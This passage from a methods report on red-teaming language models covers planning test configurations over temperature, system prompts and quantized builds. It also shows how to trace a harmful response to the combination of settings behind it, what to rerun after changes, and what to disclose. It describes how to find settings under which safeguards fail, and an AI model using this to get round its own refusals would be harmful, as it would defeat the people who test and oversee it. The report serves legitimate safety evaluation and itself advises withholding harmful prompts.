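These rows cover all 179 valid pairs and 739 of the 795 valid triples (93%). Every pair that doesn't involve temperature 0 also occurs at a temperature above 0, which avoids the gap in the 17-row array.

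### Dividing the budget

With 500 prompts and ten responses to each, the three levels of thoroughness cost:

| What the plan covers | Configurations | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, plus a few extra rows | about 20 | 100,000 |
| Also all triples of temperature, system prompt and build | at least 64 | 320,000 |
| Everything | 1,344 | 6,720,000 |

Greedy rows need only one response per prompt, which reduces the 64-row plan to 248,000 responses. That is still well over budget, so the team has to use fewer prompts or fewer responses per prompt.

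One solution is to keep all 500 prompts and collect two responses to each in the 48 rows above temperature 0. Each of those rows still gets 1,000 responses, enough for a 95% chance of detecting an average failure rate of 0.3%. The plan is much less sensitive to a failure on a single prompt. If the failure occurs in only one row, its rate must be 78% to give a 95% chance of seeing it in two responses, compared with 26% for ten. A failure caused by one system prompt and one build together occurs in three of these rows, so the required rate falls to 39%. For a failure caused by one build alone, it is 12%.

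A team that cares about a few particular requests, such as instructions for a specific weapon, may therefore prefer 20 configurations with ten responses per prompt. For a team that wants to know which settings matter, the 64 rows are the better purchase:

| Part of the plan | Configurations | Prompts × responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run | 64 | 5 × 1 | 320 |
| Array above temperature 0 | 48 | 500 × 2 | 48,000 |
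| Array at temperature 0 | 16 | 500 × 1 | 8,000 |
| Extra responses for the default | 1 | 500 × 8 | 4,000 |
| Random draws from actual use | 60 | 200 × 1 | 12,000 |
| Reserve | | | 27,680 |

The team uses the trial run to find configurations that crash, misplaced markers in the prompt, and length limits that are too short. A limit that is too short can ruin a whole evaluation. When Verma raised the limit from eight tokens to 1,024 in a test on math problems, one model's accuracy rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. In a safety test, a short limit could cut off responses before they become harmful, so the team should check how many responses reach the limit.

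The 60 random draws come from the usage distribution, and each uses a fresh random selection of 200 prompts. Popular configurations may come up several times, and every draw counts. The results give an estimate of the average failure rate in actual use, which the array can't provide. A company can take the usage distribution from its own logs. For open weights, download counts for each build are a partial guide, but they don't show which temperature people choose.

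Part of the reserve should go to retesting the worst results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators to adjust settings on one set of test items and report results on another. The procedure comes from the UK AI Security Institute. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustment and the rest for the final result. The team could hold back 200 prompts in addition to the 500 and use them to retest the three worst configurations. At ten responses per prompt for each configuration, this takes 6,000 responses.

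If the team can store token scores, it can also reweight responses from rows with top-p and top-k off. At temperature 1.0, the array has such a row for only four of the 16 pairs of system prompt and build. Adding the other 12, with two responses to each of 500 prompts, would take 12,000 responses from the reserve. The team could then screen all 81 sampling configurations for each pair and run the most worrying of them. This is worth doing only if a small trial shows that the weights are reasonably even.

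To analyze the results, the team can fit a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each prompt along with the effects of the settings. NIST tried this on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. According to NIST's summary, the mixed model also shows how much of the variation comes from each source, which would help the team decide whether to add more prompts or more repeats in the next round. NIST's benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, though, and a refusal test with very few failures may not contain enough information to fit the mixed model well.

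### After a failure

Suppose one response in the main run is harmful. It came from the row with the role prompt, the first 4-bit build, temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7, top-k off and a penalty of 1.2. A person should first read the response to rule out a mistake by the judge. The team then sends the same prompt 70 more times under the same configuration and leaves the original response out of the new estimate.

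It should also send the prompt 70 times under the default settings. If the failure rate is about the same, the prompt is causing the failures and there is no combination of settings to look for.

With ordinary software, a tester can narrow down the cause of a failure by ruling out combinations that also occur in rows that passed, provided the faulty combination fails every time. A tester can't rule out combinations this way with a language model, because two harmless responses are weak evidence that a combination is safe.

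The team therefore returns each unusual setting to its default, one at a time. The results might look like this:

| Configuration | Harmful responses out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Original failing row | 14 |
| Temperature back to 0.7 | 13 |
| Top-p off | 15 |
| Penalty off | 12 |
| Generic system prompt | 0 |
| 16-bit build | 1 |

The failure almost disappears when the team removes either the role prompt or the 4-bit build, so both seem necessary. The other three settings make little difference. With 70 responses per configuration, the team has at least an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 20% from one of 2%, even after dividing the 5% significance level among the five comparisons.

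The team then runs the reverse test, starting from the default settings and changing only the system prompt and the build. If about 20% of the responses are again harmful, those two levels are enough to cause the failure. If not, the failure also depends on another setting in the original row.

Resetting one setting at a time can miss a cause when another setting can produce the same failure. If a high temperature and a penalty of 1.2 are each enough to trigger the failure, resetting one leaves the other in place, so the failure continues and neither setting appears to matter. When no single reset helps, the team should reset settings in pairs.

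Once the team knows the combination, it can find out how far the problem extends. The role prompt and this 4-bit build occur together in 84 configurations. The team can estimate the average failure rate across these by drawing ten at random and testing each with one response to each of the 500 prompts, which takes 5,000 responses. It should also try levels outside the original list, especially other role prompts and other builds made by the same method, because a problem with one sentence in one system prompt needs a different fix from a problem with every role prompt.

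If the main run finds dozens of failures, the team can't investigate them all this way, but it can group them by the settings they share and examine one or two prompts from each group.

### What to rerun after a change

The team can use the array to find which rows to repeat after a change. Each system prompt and each build appears in 16 rows, 12 above temperature 0 and four at 0. If someone edits the role prompt or remakes the first 4-bit build, rerunning its 16 rows takes 14,000 responses. Those rows pair the changed prompt or build with every level of the other settings. Replacing temperature 1.0 with 1.3 means rerunning 16 rows, which takes 16,000 responses. New training changes all the builds, so the team has to rerun everything.

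A new inference engine can also affect every row, but a smaller test may show whether a full rerun is needed. The team can repeat the 16 greedy rows on the new engine, which takes 8,000 responses, and compare the labels prompt by prompt. If 5% of labels change in random directions, the standard error of the net shift in one row is about one percentage point. A shift of several points would justify rerunning the array.

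Test runs with greedy decoding can't show whether the order in which temperature and top-p are applied has changed. To check this, the team can give both engines the same prompt at temperature 0.3 and top-p 0.7, then compare the token probabilities after both settings are applied. If the engines don't report these probabilities, the team has to compare sampled responses.

When the budget is limited, Kadadekar recommends checking quantization first, then batching, then the effect of other requests in the same batch. Whatever has changed, the team should also rerun every combination that failed before, including those it believes the developer has fixed.

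Hosted models can change without notice. Sending a small set of prompts every week under the same configuration can detect some of these changes. Prompts that the model refuses about half the time are the most useful, because a small change in token scores affects their failure rates the most.

Under the EU code, developers also commit to updating their safety reports when the model's use, its tools or its computing power at inference change materially. A developer that changes the model deliberately has to finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. The European Commission's text does not specify which individual tests to repeat, so developers would still need a plan like this one to decide.

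### What to disclose

A report should give the value the software actually used for every setting, not just write "default". NVIDIA's *Inference Parameters* warns that when a request leaves out temperature or top-p, the provider's own values apply, and that these differ between providers and models.

Li and colleagues propose a disclosure card for benchmark scores. Adapted to the running example, it would contain:

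| Field | What the team would enter |
|---|---|
| Exact settings | Every level in each of the 64 rows, with a digital fingerprint of each weight file |
| Score | The default's failure rate and its uncertainty |
| Nearby scores | The lowest, average and highest rates in the array |
| Stability of the verdict | How often two configurations disagree about whether the model passes |
| Stability of the ranking | How often the order of models changes, if the report compares models |
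| Scope | What the team did not vary, such as batch size or conversation length |

For the fourth field, suppose 60 of the 64 configurations have a failure rate below the allowed limit and four do not. Two configurations picked at random then lead to different verdicts 12% of the time. Someone outside the team should set the limit, because the team could otherwise choose one that makes the verdict look stable.

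The card has the same weakness on a larger scale. A developer can choose a set of configurations that all give good results, fill in every field truthfully and still leave a false impression. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an independent authority should govern the card's use. A simpler precaution is to publish the levels and the array before running any tests.

Reporting every setting doesn't guarantee that others will get the same score. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular evaluation programs with the same nominal settings, and it scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7% on a truthfulness benchmark. The programs presented and scored the answers differently, and they may also have selected different questions. The team should therefore also publish its evaluation code and the judge's instructions.

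A red team should also keep the raw responses so that others can judge them again. Verma scored one fixed set of answers to math problems with three programs for extracting the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. According to Verma, a record of the model version, software, settings and scoring method lets someone repeat a run. Adding details such as the order in which requests arrived and how the server batched them might also let them reproduce it exactly. Most red teams only need a record that lets others repeat the run.

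Official guidance covers much of this, but little of it was written for refusal tests. NIST published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft runs from choosing benchmarks to reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft with guidance that asks evaluators to document and justify their choice of temperature, top-p and top-k, and to record the provider, any known details of how it serves the model, and whether safeguards were on. It also advises choosing statistics to suit the purpose, such as an average for typical performance and a worst case for risk. The guidance explicitly leaves out red teaming and refusal testing, but its advice on settings applies to them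 just as well, since the same settings affect those tests too.

The EU code covers tests of safeguards. Developers commit to telling the EU's AI Office how they conducted each relevant evaluation and how scores compare "across the evaluation settings". They also commit to providing at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. But the code's appendix on evaluations mentions tools and computing time, not temperature, top-p or quantization, so a developer could read it as allowing them to report results at only one temperature.

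The code also requires developers to provide "the system prompt", although one model may run with many. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* raises this problem and proposes checking that a developer has provided the system prompts for all of its own products that use the model. A red team would do better to choose system prompts to test from such a list than to invent them, though the list would leave out those that other companies write.

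Publishing both the exact prompt and the configuration that produced a dangerous answer shows readers how to get it. The team can instead publish the array, the counts and the settings responsible, and share the harmful prompts and responses only with the developer and with evaluators who need to check the result.
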